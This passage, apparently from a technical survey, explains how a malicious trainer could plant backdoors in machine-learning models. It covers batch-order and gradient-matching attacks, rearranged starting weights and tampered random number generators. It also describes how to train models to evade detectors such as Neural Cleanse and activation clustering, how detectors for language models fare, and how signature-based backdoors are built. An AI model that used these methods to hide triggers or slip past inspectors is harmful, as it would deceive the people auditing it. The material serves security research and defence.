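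The formula above covers plain gradient descent. Many models, including most language models, train with optimizers such as AdamW, which keep a running average of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) showed that with such an optimizer, the effect of order over a short stretch of training grows with η and not η², so at small learning rates it is much larger than under plain gradient descent. In one typical setting, the first of 16 gradients counted about eight times as much as the last by the end of the stretch. The paper does not describe an attack, and random reshuffling tends to average the effect away, but an attacker who controls the order could choose one that preserves it.

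### Building a backdoor from ordinary examples

Gradient descent never sees the examples in a batch, only their average gradient. If a batch of genuine examples has nearly the same average gradient as a poisoned batch, training on it moves the weights in nearly the same way. At each step the attacker therefore builds a poisoned batch X̂, computes its gradient without training on it, and searches the real data for the batch X that minimises

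‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖²

Suppose the loan classifier has two weights, and a batch of triggered applications marked "approve" has an average gradient of (1, −1). Snoogle has four genuine applications to choose from:

- A has gradient (3, 1).
- B has gradient (−1, −2).
- C has gradient (2, 2).
- D has gradient (−2, 1).

The gradients of A and B average (1, −0.5), which is 0.5 from the target. The next best pair, B and C, is 1.1 away, and the closest single gradient, B's, is 2.2 away. With a learning rate of 0.1, the poisoned batch would have moved the weights by (−0.1, +0.1). A and B, which are both real applications with correct labels, move them by (−0.1, +0.05).

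The search can fail. For example, if every genuine gradient were a multiple of (1, 2) and the target were (1, 1), no batch's gradient could get closer to the target than about 0.45. A similar limit applies to a linear classifier, where each example's gradient is a multiple of its inputs. If the classifier had an input for "amount ends in 13" and no genuine application had that ending, no choice of genuine applications could change that input's weight.

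Shumailov and colleagues argue that an attacker who samples for long enough can match any gradient, provided the natural gradients vary in every direction. A large network cannot meet that condition exactly, so the attack has to rely on approximate matches. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images give at most 50,000 independent gradients, while VGG16, the network in their main experiment, has millions of weights.

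For each poisoned batch, the attacker drew 300 random batches and kept the closest. About 30% of each batch stayed ordinary data so the model kept learning its main task. VGG16 trained for ten epochs with up to 20 chosen batches mixed into each 50,000 examples, followed by 80 chosen batches in a row. The paper elsewhere gives that last number as 10 and as 90, but most models learned the backdoor within three to five batches. The two triggers were a flag-like pattern across the whole image and nine white lines at the top.

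| Training | Clean accuracy, batches of 32 / 64 / 128 | Attack success, batches of 32 / 64 / 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 79.6% / 81.3% / 81.7% | 10.9% / 9.8% / 10.0% |
| Poisoned data | 73.3% / 79.5% / 80.5% | 99.7% / 99.6% / 99.7% |
| Chosen real data, flag, white-box | 78.5% / 83.0% / 82.3% | 91.0% / 77.1% / 69.5% |
| Chosen real data, flag, black-box | 80.2% / 83.4% / 81.5% | 56.3% / 48.8% / 68.1% |
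| Chosen real data, lines, white-box | 78.0% / 82.8% / 82.9% | 33.9% / 25.0% / 21.8% |
| Chosen real data, lines, black-box | 80.8% / 82.6% / 81.1% | 17.6% / 16.6% / 16.2% |

The attack creates a backdoor using only correctly labelled photographs, and it barely reduces clean accuracy. However, it is much less reliable than poisoning the data. It works well only with the flag trigger, and both triggers alter about 30% of the image, while the white square that Wang and colleagues used covered 1%. Success also varied with the attacker's target label, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points in the best case and around 20 in most of the other flag runs. The paper's headline success rates are 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box attacker, but they come from different batch sizes. The 91% came from batches of 32. At that batch size, the black-box attacker reached 56%.

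With batches of 32, the flag in the black-box attack made the model wrong on 79% of images but produced the attacker's label on only 56%, so some of the attack's effect was general misclassification. Because the chosen batches came last in training, these figures don't show whether the backdoor would survive further training on ordinary data.

*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a more effective search. Training code often applies random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to each image so that the model learns to ignore them. One method, AugMix, blends several altered copies of an image using random weights. Because these weights are continuous, an attacker can adjust them by gradient descent until the batch's gradient matches the poisoned one, rather than picking the closest of 300 random batches. Rance and colleagues report that this significantly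 outperforms the batch-order backdoor. Unlike in the batch-order attack, the attacker alters the images, but they still look like ordinary AugMix output.

Snoogle has little need for any of this if nobody checks its work, since it can train on poisoned data and get 99.7%. Matching becomes useful when the bank asks for a log of every batch. The log would be accurate, since every example in it would be genuine and replaying it would reproduce the delivered weights. To rule out the attack, the bank would have to know that nobody had picked the batches, for instance because the random numbers came from a source it trusts.

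Snoogle might instead train on poisoned data and invent a clean log afterwards, but that looks harder. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that different batches can have exactly the same gradient. The method for constructing such batches doesn't guarantee valid images, with whole-number pixel values in the allowed range, and finding valid ones remains the main obstacle.

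### What is known about language models

There is little evidence on large language models, and there seems to be no published case of anyone planting a backdoor in one through data order alone. Shumailov and colleagues tried their attack on a small news classifier, with 50 commas as the trigger. With batches of 32, the white-box attack succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 16% for a model trained normally, and accuracy on clean inputs fell from 83.8% to 78.5%. With batches of 128, it succeeded only 5% of the time.

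The closest work on large models is the gradient matching in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), which searched harmless instruction data for examples whose gradients would also lower the loss on harmful ones. It looked for these examples because fine-tuning a chat model on them (training it further) is more likely to weaken its safety training. An attacker who only supplies data could do this too, since the method depends on which examples are chosen, not on their order.

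Other studies suggest that order could matter at this scale:

- In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), language models pretrained on data sorted by difficulty did better than models given the same data shuffled.
- In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), models needed to see more poisoned samples when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. A malicious trainer can choose how thinly to spread the poison. Someone who only slips documents into the training data usually can't.
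- Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of maths and code, using 25 random orders for each. At the highest learning rate, a comparison based on one order per mixture would pick the wrong winner 44% of the time. The true gap between the mixtures was tiny, however.

### Harmful starting weights

An attacker who controls the random numbers can also interfere before the first batch arrives. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, took normally drawn starting weights and only rearranged them. Many networks pass each layer's output through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Consider two layers with the weights

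A = [−2 −1; 1 2] and B = [2 −1; 1 −2]

where the semicolon separates rows. For an input of (1, 1), the first layer gives (−3, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3). The second gives (−3, −6), which becomes (0, 0). The same thing happens for any positive input. A network whose outputs are all stuck at zero passes back no gradient, so it can't learn. Both matrices contain the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 2, so a check of their average, spread or histogram would show nothing odd.

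A user would notice a network that learned nothing, so the practical version leaves some neurons working. This version cut accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, from over 90% to about 50%, and on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 50%. The attacker needs no knowledge of the training data. A user who checked the arrangement could easily catch the full version, because the probability that a random draw would separate the small and large halves of a 100-by-100 matrix this neatly is below 10^−3000.

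This attack damages the model but does not plant a backdoor. Choosing the starting weights can plant one, as in the white-box undetectable construction of Goldwasser and colleagues.

A data poisoner can use part of this idea. Li and colleagues rearranged the weights of their own copy of a network in this way, then searched for images whose gradients resembled those in the damaged copy. They added 200 such images, all with the same label, to a victim's training set. The victim started from its own random weights and shuffled the data, yet for eight of the ten possible labels its accuracy after five epochs was around 87%, against 96% without the attack. This attack did far more damage than their ordering attack.

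### Faulty random number generators

Computers usually produce random numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can work out the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how popular machine learning software chooses seeds. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and PyTorch falls back on the system clock on 32-bit Windows. An outsider who recovers a seed can predict the starting weights, the order of the batches and the neurons that training temporarily switches off. This gives a data poisoner information that normally only the trainer has, though predicting these things is less powerful than choosing them.

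Bad randomness can also spoil the tools that people use to check a model. Randomised smoothing is a method for certifying that small changes to an input won't change the answer. It adds random noise to the input thousands of times and takes a vote. If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

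where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With only two labels and σ = 0.25, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% vote gives 0.58. Noise that makes the vote look more lopsided than it should therefore inflates the guarantee.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, did this by altering the generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. One of the 64 bits in each random number decides whether the noise is positive or negative. Their strongest attack made the noise always positive. On CIFAR-10, this inflated the certified radius by more than half for 28% of the images whose predicted label stayed the same, and by up to 81 times. Accuracy did not change enough to raise suspicion.

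The randomness tests recommended by NIST can detect the attack if the tester uses enough data, although the paper's summary states that they fail to. On streams of a million bits, the strongest version failed the simplest test, which counts ones and zeros, every time. A milder version, which inflated the radius by more than half for only 9% of images, passed that test in 299 of 1,000 tries, when a good generator should pass at least 980. The tests missed it on streams of up to about 100,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits NIST recommends as a minimum for the three most sensitive tests.

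Attackers have tampered with random number generators before. Dahiya and colleagues recall that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, pushed a generator with a backdoor into a cryptographic standard, and that the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. More recently, the attack in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) targeted the random seeds used to watermark text from language models. These seeds are used when a model generates text, not when it trains.

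Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that finds a library's calls to random functions and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. Replacing them slows the program moderately, and testing the random numbers during the run slows it a lot. The tool could help a bank that trains its own models, but Snoogle could leave it out.

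## Training a model to pass a particular detector

A bank that cannot watch Snoogle train the classifier can still examine the finished model, most likely with a published detector. Snoogle can download the same detector and run it before delivery. Since Snoogle also writes the loss, it can train the model until the detector finds nothing:

ℓ = ℓ_main + ℓ_backdoor + λ·S

Here S is whatever the detector measures, defined so that lower values look less suspicious, and λ sets how much accuracy the trainer will give up to lower S. The evasion term that got the blind attack past Neural Cleanse had this form. A malicious trainer can use such a term more effectively than a blind attacker, because the trainer can see the detector's result, change λ and train again. A data poisoner can't add a term to the loss, though some kinds of poisoned data are harder to detect than others.

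Gradient descent can lower S only if S changes smoothly with the weights. Many detectors end in a step whose output doesn't change smoothly, such as sorting examples into clusters. The trainer can work around this by training a second network to stand in for the detector, or by correcting the weights directly between epochs.

### Making triggered inputs look ordinary inside the network

The spectral signatures method works because triggered images and genuine images with the same label produce different representations. A related method, activation clustering, compresses each representation to 10 or 15 numbers and splits each label's examples into two groups to try to isolate the poison in one of them. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, attacked both methods' assumption that the representations differ.

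They trained a small second network, the discriminator D, alongside the classifier. D receives the representation H(x) of an input x and guesses whether x carried the trigger. Its loss, ℓ_D, is small when it guesses well. The classifier trains on

ℓ(f(x), y) − λ·ℓ_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

where B(x) is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one. Each step moves D's weights to lower ℓ_D and the classifier's weights to raise it. Suppose D is 90% sure that a triggered image is triggered. Its loss on that image is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the classifier blurs the difference until D can only guess evenly, D's loss rises to 0.69. With λ at 10, the value used for one of the networks, this lowers the classifier's total loss by 5.9. For comparison, a blind guess among ten labels costs only 2.3, so the classifier has a strong incentive to hide the trigger.

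The training can't hide the trigger completely. The layers after H receive only H(x), so if triggered images had exactly the same distribution of representations as all clean images, they would get the target label only as often as clean images do, about one time in ten on CIFAR-10. But the training can make their representations resemble those of clean images *of the target label*, which is enough to get past both filters because they examine one label at a time.

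Tan and Shokri tested DenseNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They stamped a white four-by-four square on 5% of the training images, relabelled them and trained as usual for 100 epochs. They then continued training with the discriminator, and 30 more epochs were enough to beat the two filters. Finally, they ran each filter on the poisoned training set, removed what it flagged, retrained on the rest and measured the attack success rate.

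| Network and data | After spectral signatures, without → with discriminator | After activation clustering, without → with discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% → 97.3% | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% → 97.3% | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% → 90.3% | 1.1% → 74.3% |

Spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data without the discriminator, but between 47% and 69% with it. On CIFAR-10 this is roughly what random removal would achieve, since the filter discards 46.5% of the images with the target label, and discarding that many at random would leave 53.5% of the poison. On the traffic signs the filter did worse than random removal. It discarded 69% of the images with the target label, yet more than half of the poison survived, so it was mostly removing genuine signs.

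These numbers depend on who trained the network that scores the images. In Tran and colleagues' defence, the user trains that network without a discriminator. Here the defender scored the images with the attacker's network. The result therefore applies to a bank that receives both the model and the poisoned data from Snoogle, and trusts the model to judge the data. Tan and Shokri also don't tabulate clean accuracy before and after the extra training, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy the model loses when the attacker hides the backdoor.

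They wrote a second, narrower term against a repair method that Wang and colleagues proposed along with Neural Cleanse. That method removes neurons in order of

|z̄_clean − z̄_trigger|

the gap between a neuron's average output on clean inputs and on triggered ones. The attacker first runs the method on an ordinary backdoored model to learn which neurons it would remove. Further training then shrinks those neurons' outputs by a factor of 100,000 or more and keeps the others as they were. The gaps shrink by the same factor, so the method removes healthy neurons first.

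Tan and Shokri gave the defender the exact trigger. On a DenseNet trained on traffic signs, the method completely removed an ordinary backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. With the added term, clean accuracy collapsed and attack success rose, because removing healthy neurons left the backdoor's signal relatively stronger. The general discriminator needed 1,000 epochs to resist the same method, and on the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 the defender could remove that backdoor only by letting accuracy fall to 20%. The method failed even on ordinary backdoors in two of the four combinations of network and data, and the team left those two out of the comparison.

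### Leaving a trigger search little to find

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes a network give every image the same label. Poisoning often teaches the network a looser rule than the attacker intended, so several patterns besides the real trigger also work, and the search can find any of them. An attacker can tighten the rule so that fewer of these other patterns work.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a competition in which the organisers did this to thousands of networks ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). They started from the weights of an honest network and trained it further with a loss that, in outline, has four parts:

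ℓ = ℓ_main + ℓ_trigger + λ₁·ℓ_similarity + λ₂·ℓ_specificity

The similarity part penalises the network for differing from honest networks. The specificity part puts wrong triggers on images and penalises any answer except the correct label. A gradient search improves a candidate patch step by step, relying on near misses that already change the network's answer on a few images. If near misses have no effect, the search probably has much less to guide it.

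The competition scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Recent detectors had often scored above 90% on ordinary backdoors. On the organisers' networks, which covered four image datasets, the well-known detectors Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS scored 73.7%, 63.4% and 62.9%. MNTD is itself a neural network, trained on examples of honest and backdoored models.

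In another track, contestants played the attacker. Each team submitted 200 backdoored networks that read handwritten digits, every one with an attack success rate above 97%, and the organisers took the best score that any of three detectors achieved against them. The best detector score was 94.1% against ordinary backdoors and 73.9% against the organisers' own evasive backdoors. The three best teams reduced it to 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%. One detector, MNTD, had trained on other networks from the same submission and still did no better than chance. Another used the networks' accuracy, so a team that made its backdoors harder to detect by sacrificing accuracy would have risked exposure.

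The scoring rewarded teams for pushing the two simpler detectors below 50%, which was a flaw because an inspector who reversed those detectors' scores would have done better than chance. Even after allowing for this, the winning networks were harder to detect than the organisers'.

### Spreading the backdoor across the weights

An inspector who has the weights can ignore inputs and representations and look for neurons that seem too powerful. Ordinary backdoor training gives a few neurons unusually large weights so that a small trigger can override everything else in a picture. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested twelve earlier attacks, several of them designed for stealth, against nine defences that prune or retrain a network. Every attack failed against at least one defence. FT-SAM, a retraining method that targets unusually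 large weights, cut the success rate of all twelve attacks to below 25%.

Their own attack, Grond, adds a correction between epochs and no extra term in the loss. For each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature map), it computes an upper bound σ on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. The bound comes from the weights alone, so the check needs no data. After every epoch, any channel with

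σ > mean(σ) + 3·std(σ)

has its weights replaced by the layer's average weights. Setting them to zero instead prevented the training from converging.

Suppose a layer has sixteen channels. Fifteen have a bound of 1, and one, which carries the backdoor, has a bound of 5. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97, so the threshold is about 4.2 and the correction wipes the backdoor channel. The model then has to learn the backdoor again. If it spreads the same excess over four channels, each with a bound of 2, the mean is still 1.25 but the threshold drops to about 2.5, and all four channels survive. Over many epochs, repeating the correction favors a backdoor spread thinly across channels.

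The trigger also helps the network pass the detector. It is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker optimises it on a separate network to push images towards the target label, and adds it only to training images that have that label, so the backdoored network has less to learn.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained 60 backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, 20 at each of three poisoning rates, and ran five detectors on each. Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the 60, its refinement TABOR flagged 7, and a newer method, BTI-DBF, flagged 11. FeatureRE, which searches for the trigger in the network's representations and had averaged 93% detection accuracy against seven earlier attacks, flagged none. Unicorn also identified none, but it tended to name every label as a target even in clean models, so it was hardly working as a detector. The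 comparison includes no clean networks, so it doesn't show whether the 26 alarms are more than the detectors' usual rate of false alarms would produce.

Grond's networks lost little clean accuracy, scoring between 93.4% and 94.4% against 94.8% for an honestly trained network. Attack success was between 92.9% and 98.0%, and it was still between 77% and 80% after FT-SAM. Much of this resistance to FT-SAM came from the correction step. On a different architecture, InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM cut attack success to 2.4% when the attacker left the correction out, but only to 92.0% when it was used.

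Grond still failed some tests. FT-SAM cut its attack success to between 17% and 24% on a DenseNet, and to 2.2% when the attacker optimised the trigger on a different architecture and planted it in a small InceptionNeXt. CT, a defence that trains a network on deliberately confusing labels to expose poisoned images, found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 115 of 1,250 at half that rate. However, CT needs the training set, and Snoogle would not hand over the poisoned one.

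### Detectors built in reply

The competition ended with a round in which teams tried to detect networks made by one of the three best evasion methods. Neural Cleanse scored 60.3% on them, and MNTD and ABS did no better than chance. Two teams scored 100% and a third scored 99.7%. In the main detection track, Neural Cleanse had scored 73.7% against the organisers' own evasive networks, and the winner scored 99.98%.

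Some of the best methods were surprisingly simple. One team fitted a basic regression to a few summary statistics of each layer's weights, and another trained a classifier on the raw weights. Mazeika and colleagues see this as good news for defenders because it suggests that planting a backdoor without leaving a mark on the weights may be hard. That is a reasonable conclusion about these networks, but it can't hold in general, because the white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues leaves no mark that an efficient inspector can find, at least in certain small networks. Teams in the detection track also had hundreds of labelled networks to learn from, made with the same methods as the ones they had to judge, while a bank that receives a single model made with a new method has no such examples.

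In *Game of Trojans* (2022), the earlier of two papers with that title, the attacker trains against a detector that is also being improved. The resulting models evaded detection every time on three image datasets. The detector caught ordinary backdoored models on two of the datasets but missed them on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, this may be because a detector tuned to the new attack is worse at catching the old one. A bank would therefore have to run the old detectors alongside the new ones.

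In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu and colleagues (2024) let the detector recalibrate whenever the attacker retrains, and prove that this repeated game ends with the attacker evading detection. Their result concerns detectors that study a model's outputs on altered inputs, so it doesn't contradict the competition, where the winning detectors examined the weights.

Other replies fix a specific weakness in a detector. To deal with the false triggers that Neural Cleanse finds in clean models, *Pick your Poison* proposes a calibrated search that compares the suspect model with a copy treated to remove backdoors, looking for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. This filters out natural weaknesses, which the two models mostly share. An attacker could counter this with a backdoor that survives the treatment, since the search would filter that out too.

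*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* reports that existing detectors struggled with backdoored models that had also undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its input. The blind attack's evasion term caused a similar problem for Neural Cleanse. To address this, the paper introduces another detector, TRODO, which tests the model on inputs unlike those it was trained for.

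Detectors can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) examined Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD under the conditions each was designed for and found each unreliable in some cases.

### Why a pass says little about the next detector

An evasion experiment estimates a detector's advantage, the difference between its alarm rates on honest and on backdoored models, only for the detectors it tests. White-box undetectability requires a negligible advantage for *every* efficient detector, so testing any number of detectors cannot establish it. In the competition, for example, MNTD did no better than guessing on networks that another method separated perfectly.

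A term added to the training objective changes only what it measures. Tan and Shokri's discriminator receives the representations from one layer, so the classifier's weights or other layers may still reveal the backdoor. Grond's correction limits how much a single channel can amplify, but does not constrain other properties, such as how the channels of successive layers line up. Training the model against a broader test closes some of these gaps, but only for differences that the test can detect, and a discriminator with three small layers can't perform every efficient computation.

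The estimates are also rough. If a detector raises no alarm on any of 60 backdoored models, its true alarm rate could still be nearly 5% with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for an attacker, but calling an advantage negligible is a claim about how it shrinks as the security parameter grows, which an experiment at one size can't establish.

By the same argument, a high detection rate on published attacks is little evidence that a detector will catch a backdoor from a trainer who has read the detector's paper. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that earlier stealthy attacks came with assurances against specific defences at most, and often with only a rule of thumb.

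### Detectors for language models

Language models are harder still to inspect, because an inspector has to search over text and the backdoor can change almost any kind of behaviour. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 2023 competition in which teams received the harmful outputs that the attackers had planted and had to find the triggers. Finding *some* prompt that forced the output was much easier than recovering the real triggers. A successful search may therefore have found an ordinary weakness in the model, as happens with Neural Cleanse on images.

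More recent detectors often work well on the backdoors they were designed for and badly on others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a detector called BEAT, which relies on the trigger changing how the model refuses harmful requests. The six models in the test had a backdoor that flips the label in a classification task and doesn't affect refusals. The attack had built its trigger into the model's internal encoding of three rare words. BEAT failed even though the models had not been trained to evade it, and the survey attributes this to the mismatch between BEAT's assumption and the backdoor.

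*LoRAScan* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ConfGuard, a detector that relies on the model being unusually confident in its output. ConfGuard did well on backdoors that make a model refuse, since refusals tend to use the same few phrases, but poorly on those that remove safety training or make the model negative about a topic. The paper's own detector is for adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. It checks one part of the adapter for spikes in activity when a prompt arrives. In tests with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and let 96.6% of the clean ones through. ONION, an older method, rejected 72.1% and let 94.4% through.

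These attacks came from an existing benchmark, so nobody had designed them to suppress the spikes. A malicious trainer could add a penalty on the spikes, as Tan and Shokri did for representations. LoRAScan also checks prompts while the model is in use, so a bank can't use it to decide before deployment whether an adapter is safe.

*EntropyScan* (2026) judges whole models that take both images and text. It measures how the model spreads its attention over an image. On 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, it caught about 97% of the backdoored ones and raised no false alarms. For ShadowCast, one of the attacks tested, it caught 95% of the backdoored models, while activation clustering, the method that Tan and Shokri beat with a discriminator, caught none.

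*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner that inspects downloadable language models without prior knowledge of the backdoor. It recovered specific trigger inputs and recognisable planted outputs from some backdoored models. However, its first trial had only three backdoored and five honest models, and it labelled honest models "suspicious" rather than "clean" because they too contained anomalies it couldn't explain. The trial also favoured the scanner, because some of the backdoored models but none of the honest ones came with a reference copy for comparison. The number of backdoors the scanner finds depends on the context of the prompts and the software that runs the model, and the paper warns that removing one source of false alarms may make the scanner miss unfamiliar kinds of backdoor.

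## A secret digital signature as the trigger

Training a backdoored model to evade a known detector doesn't guarantee that it will evade the next one. Goldwasser and colleagues get a guarantee that covers every detector that works only by querying the model. They leave the trained network unchanged and add a small circuit beside it that checks the input for a secret signature. A trainer who hands over the finished network can add this circuit, but a data poisoner can't, because in that case the user decides which operations the network performs.

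### A checksum that anyone can read

The warm-up construction works with any network N. Snoogle splits the numbers in the input into n groups and draws a secret bit for each group. The circuit computes a parity bit for each group, which is 1 if the group has an odd number of non-negative numbers and 0 otherwise. If all n parity bits equal their secret bits, the checksum holds, and the circuit replaces N's answer with the sign of one chosen input number. Otherwise the circuit leaves N's answer unchanged.

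Suppose n is 4 and the input has thirteen numbers, three in each group and one left over to choose the output.

| Group | Signs | Parity | Secret bit | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + − + | 0 | 1 | flip one sign |
| 2 | − − + | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | + + + | 1 | 0 | flip one sign |
| 4 | − + + | 0 | 0 | none |

Two flips make the checksum hold. In the worst case, all four groups need a flip and setting the output takes one more, so five changes are always enough. The secret bits are random, so any given input passes by accident with probability 1/16. A bank would soon notice a model that gave arbitrary answers to one application in sixteen. Goldwasser and colleagues intend a much larger n, such as 2048, which makes accidental passes almost impossible. The trigger may then change up to 2,049 numbers, so the input has to contain far more than that.

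Anyone who reads the network finds the circuit, including the groups and the secret bits, and so learns that the model has a backdoor and how to use it. Someone who has never seen the network can also recover the secret from triggered inputs. The signs of the numbers in every triggered input satisfy the same n parity conditions, which are linear equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination recovers these conditions from roughly as many varied examples as the input has numbers.

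### From checksum to signature

The remedy is a check that anyone can read but only Snoogle can satisfy. A digital signature does this job in everyday computing, for example when a phone verifies that an update really came from its maker. A signature scheme has three algorithms:

- **Gen** draws a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- **Sign** takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ.
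- **Verify** takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

The scheme is secure if an efficient attacker who has vk and can request signatures on any messages has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair. The proof needs a strong version of this, in which even a second signature on an already signed message counts as new. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, an assumption that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as the minimal one in cryptography.

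To plant the backdoor, Snoogle treats the input as a string of bits in three parts: a single bit y, n bits σ that can hold a signature, and everything else, w. If h is the honest model, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with sk and writes the signature over the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The model contains only vk, and Snoogle never shares sk, the backdoor key. Because the signature covers w and y, it becomes invalid if someone copies it onto another application or flips y.

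Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which are too long to fit in the last digits of a loan amount. Snoogle's $20,013 trick would have to move to something larger, such as a scanned payslip. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues stress that the signature can be far shorter than √n, where n is now the length of the input and √n is roughly how many answers must be flipped to turn most inputs into ones the model naturally gets wrong. But a 512-bit signature is shorter than √n only when the input has more than about 262,000 bits.

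### Why queries don't find it

The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so an inspector who can only submit inputs can tell them apart only by forging a signature. The proof turns a successful inspector into a forger. The forger takes vk, runs the inspector, answers its queries with the clean model h and checks each query with Verify. The chance that at least one query contains a valid signature is at least the inspector's advantage. Nobody can forge with more than negligible probability, so the advantage is also negligible.

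By the same reasoning, someone who has read the whole network may see the signature check but can't find a single input on which h̃ and h differ. A bank that discovered the circuit would know its model was backdoored but still couldn't produce an application that triggers the backdoor. Robustness tests fail for the same reason. Even if the honest training method guarantees a model with no adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored version has one, and no efficient search finds any.

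Non-replicability also holds because signatures are infeasible to forge. Suppose a rival has the model, buys as many cleaned applications as they like, and then finds two close inputs, neither of them bought, that get different answers. If either input carried a valid signature, the rival would have forged it. So, except with negligible probability, neither does, and the pair is an ordinary adversarial example.

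The purchases did not help the rival find it. The rival could have generated their own signing and verification keys, put the verification key into a copy of the model, and signed their own applications for practice. Their search would have gone the same way, and any pair it found without a valid signature would also fool Snoogle's model.

### Where the signature backdoor shows

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the verification circuit less conspicuous, though they don't try to hide it from an inspector who reads the network. Snoogle can lengthen the signature to include every intermediate step of its own verification. The network then only has to check that each step follows from a few earlier bits and that all the checks succeed, which takes a small fixed number of layers however deep the original network is. With some lattice-based signatures, four layers are enough and the circuit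 looks more like an ordinary trained network, but nobody has proved that an inspector couldn't tell the difference.

Once the bank knows where the signature goes, it can easily defend itself. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest blanking those positions in every input, or filling them with random bits, before the model processes it, though this also removes any legitimate information they held. The bank can't do this without knowing the positions, and further training is a poor substitute because gradient descent usually leaves the circuit unchanged.

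### A working version

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built what they describe as the first implementation. They put a signature verifier beside ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The attacker writes a message and its signature into the least significant bits of pixels at fixed places in a picture. Code next to the network reads them and, if the signature is valid, swaps the network's highest score with that of a wrong label.

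On CIFAR-10 the clean network was right 92.3% of the time, and accuracy on triggered pictures was 0.8%. On ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.1% to 1.0%. When the researchers hid the same data at the wrong pixel positions, accuracy didn't fall. By the stated rule no triggered picture should get the right label, and the paper doesn't explain why about 1% still did.

ImageNet pictures were also large enough to hold signatures from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Each signature takes 2,420 bytes, too much for CIFAR-10's small images.

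In the implementation, the signed message consists of text chosen by the attacker and the picture's true label, and doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. Anyone who obtains one triggered image could therefore copy the relevant bits into another, and the verifier would accept them. The theory guarantees protection against this, and signing w, as in the 2022 construction, would provide it.

Checking for the signature is also slow. Reading a Dilithium2 signature out of an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18, and the code has to check every picture because it can't know in advance which ones contain a signature. Black-box undetectability is defined only in terms of a model's answers, so a model can meet the definition and still be detectable from its response time. The delay matters less with larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel decoding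 would shorten it. The trigger is also fragile. The attack assumes that pictures reach the model unprocessed, and resizing or compressing an upload would probably destroy the signature.

The same circuit can serve a model's owner:

- As a watermark, it makes the model give secretly chosen wrong labels to 100 handwritten digits, but only to an auditor who holds valid signatures for them.
- As a form of user authentication, it scrambles the answers for anyone without a valid key.
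- To trace leaks, each customer's copy of the model gets its own set of secret labels. The researchers simulated 100 customers.

| Use and measure | With the right key or labels (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Without (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark, match with the secret labels | 100% / 100% | 14% / 0% |
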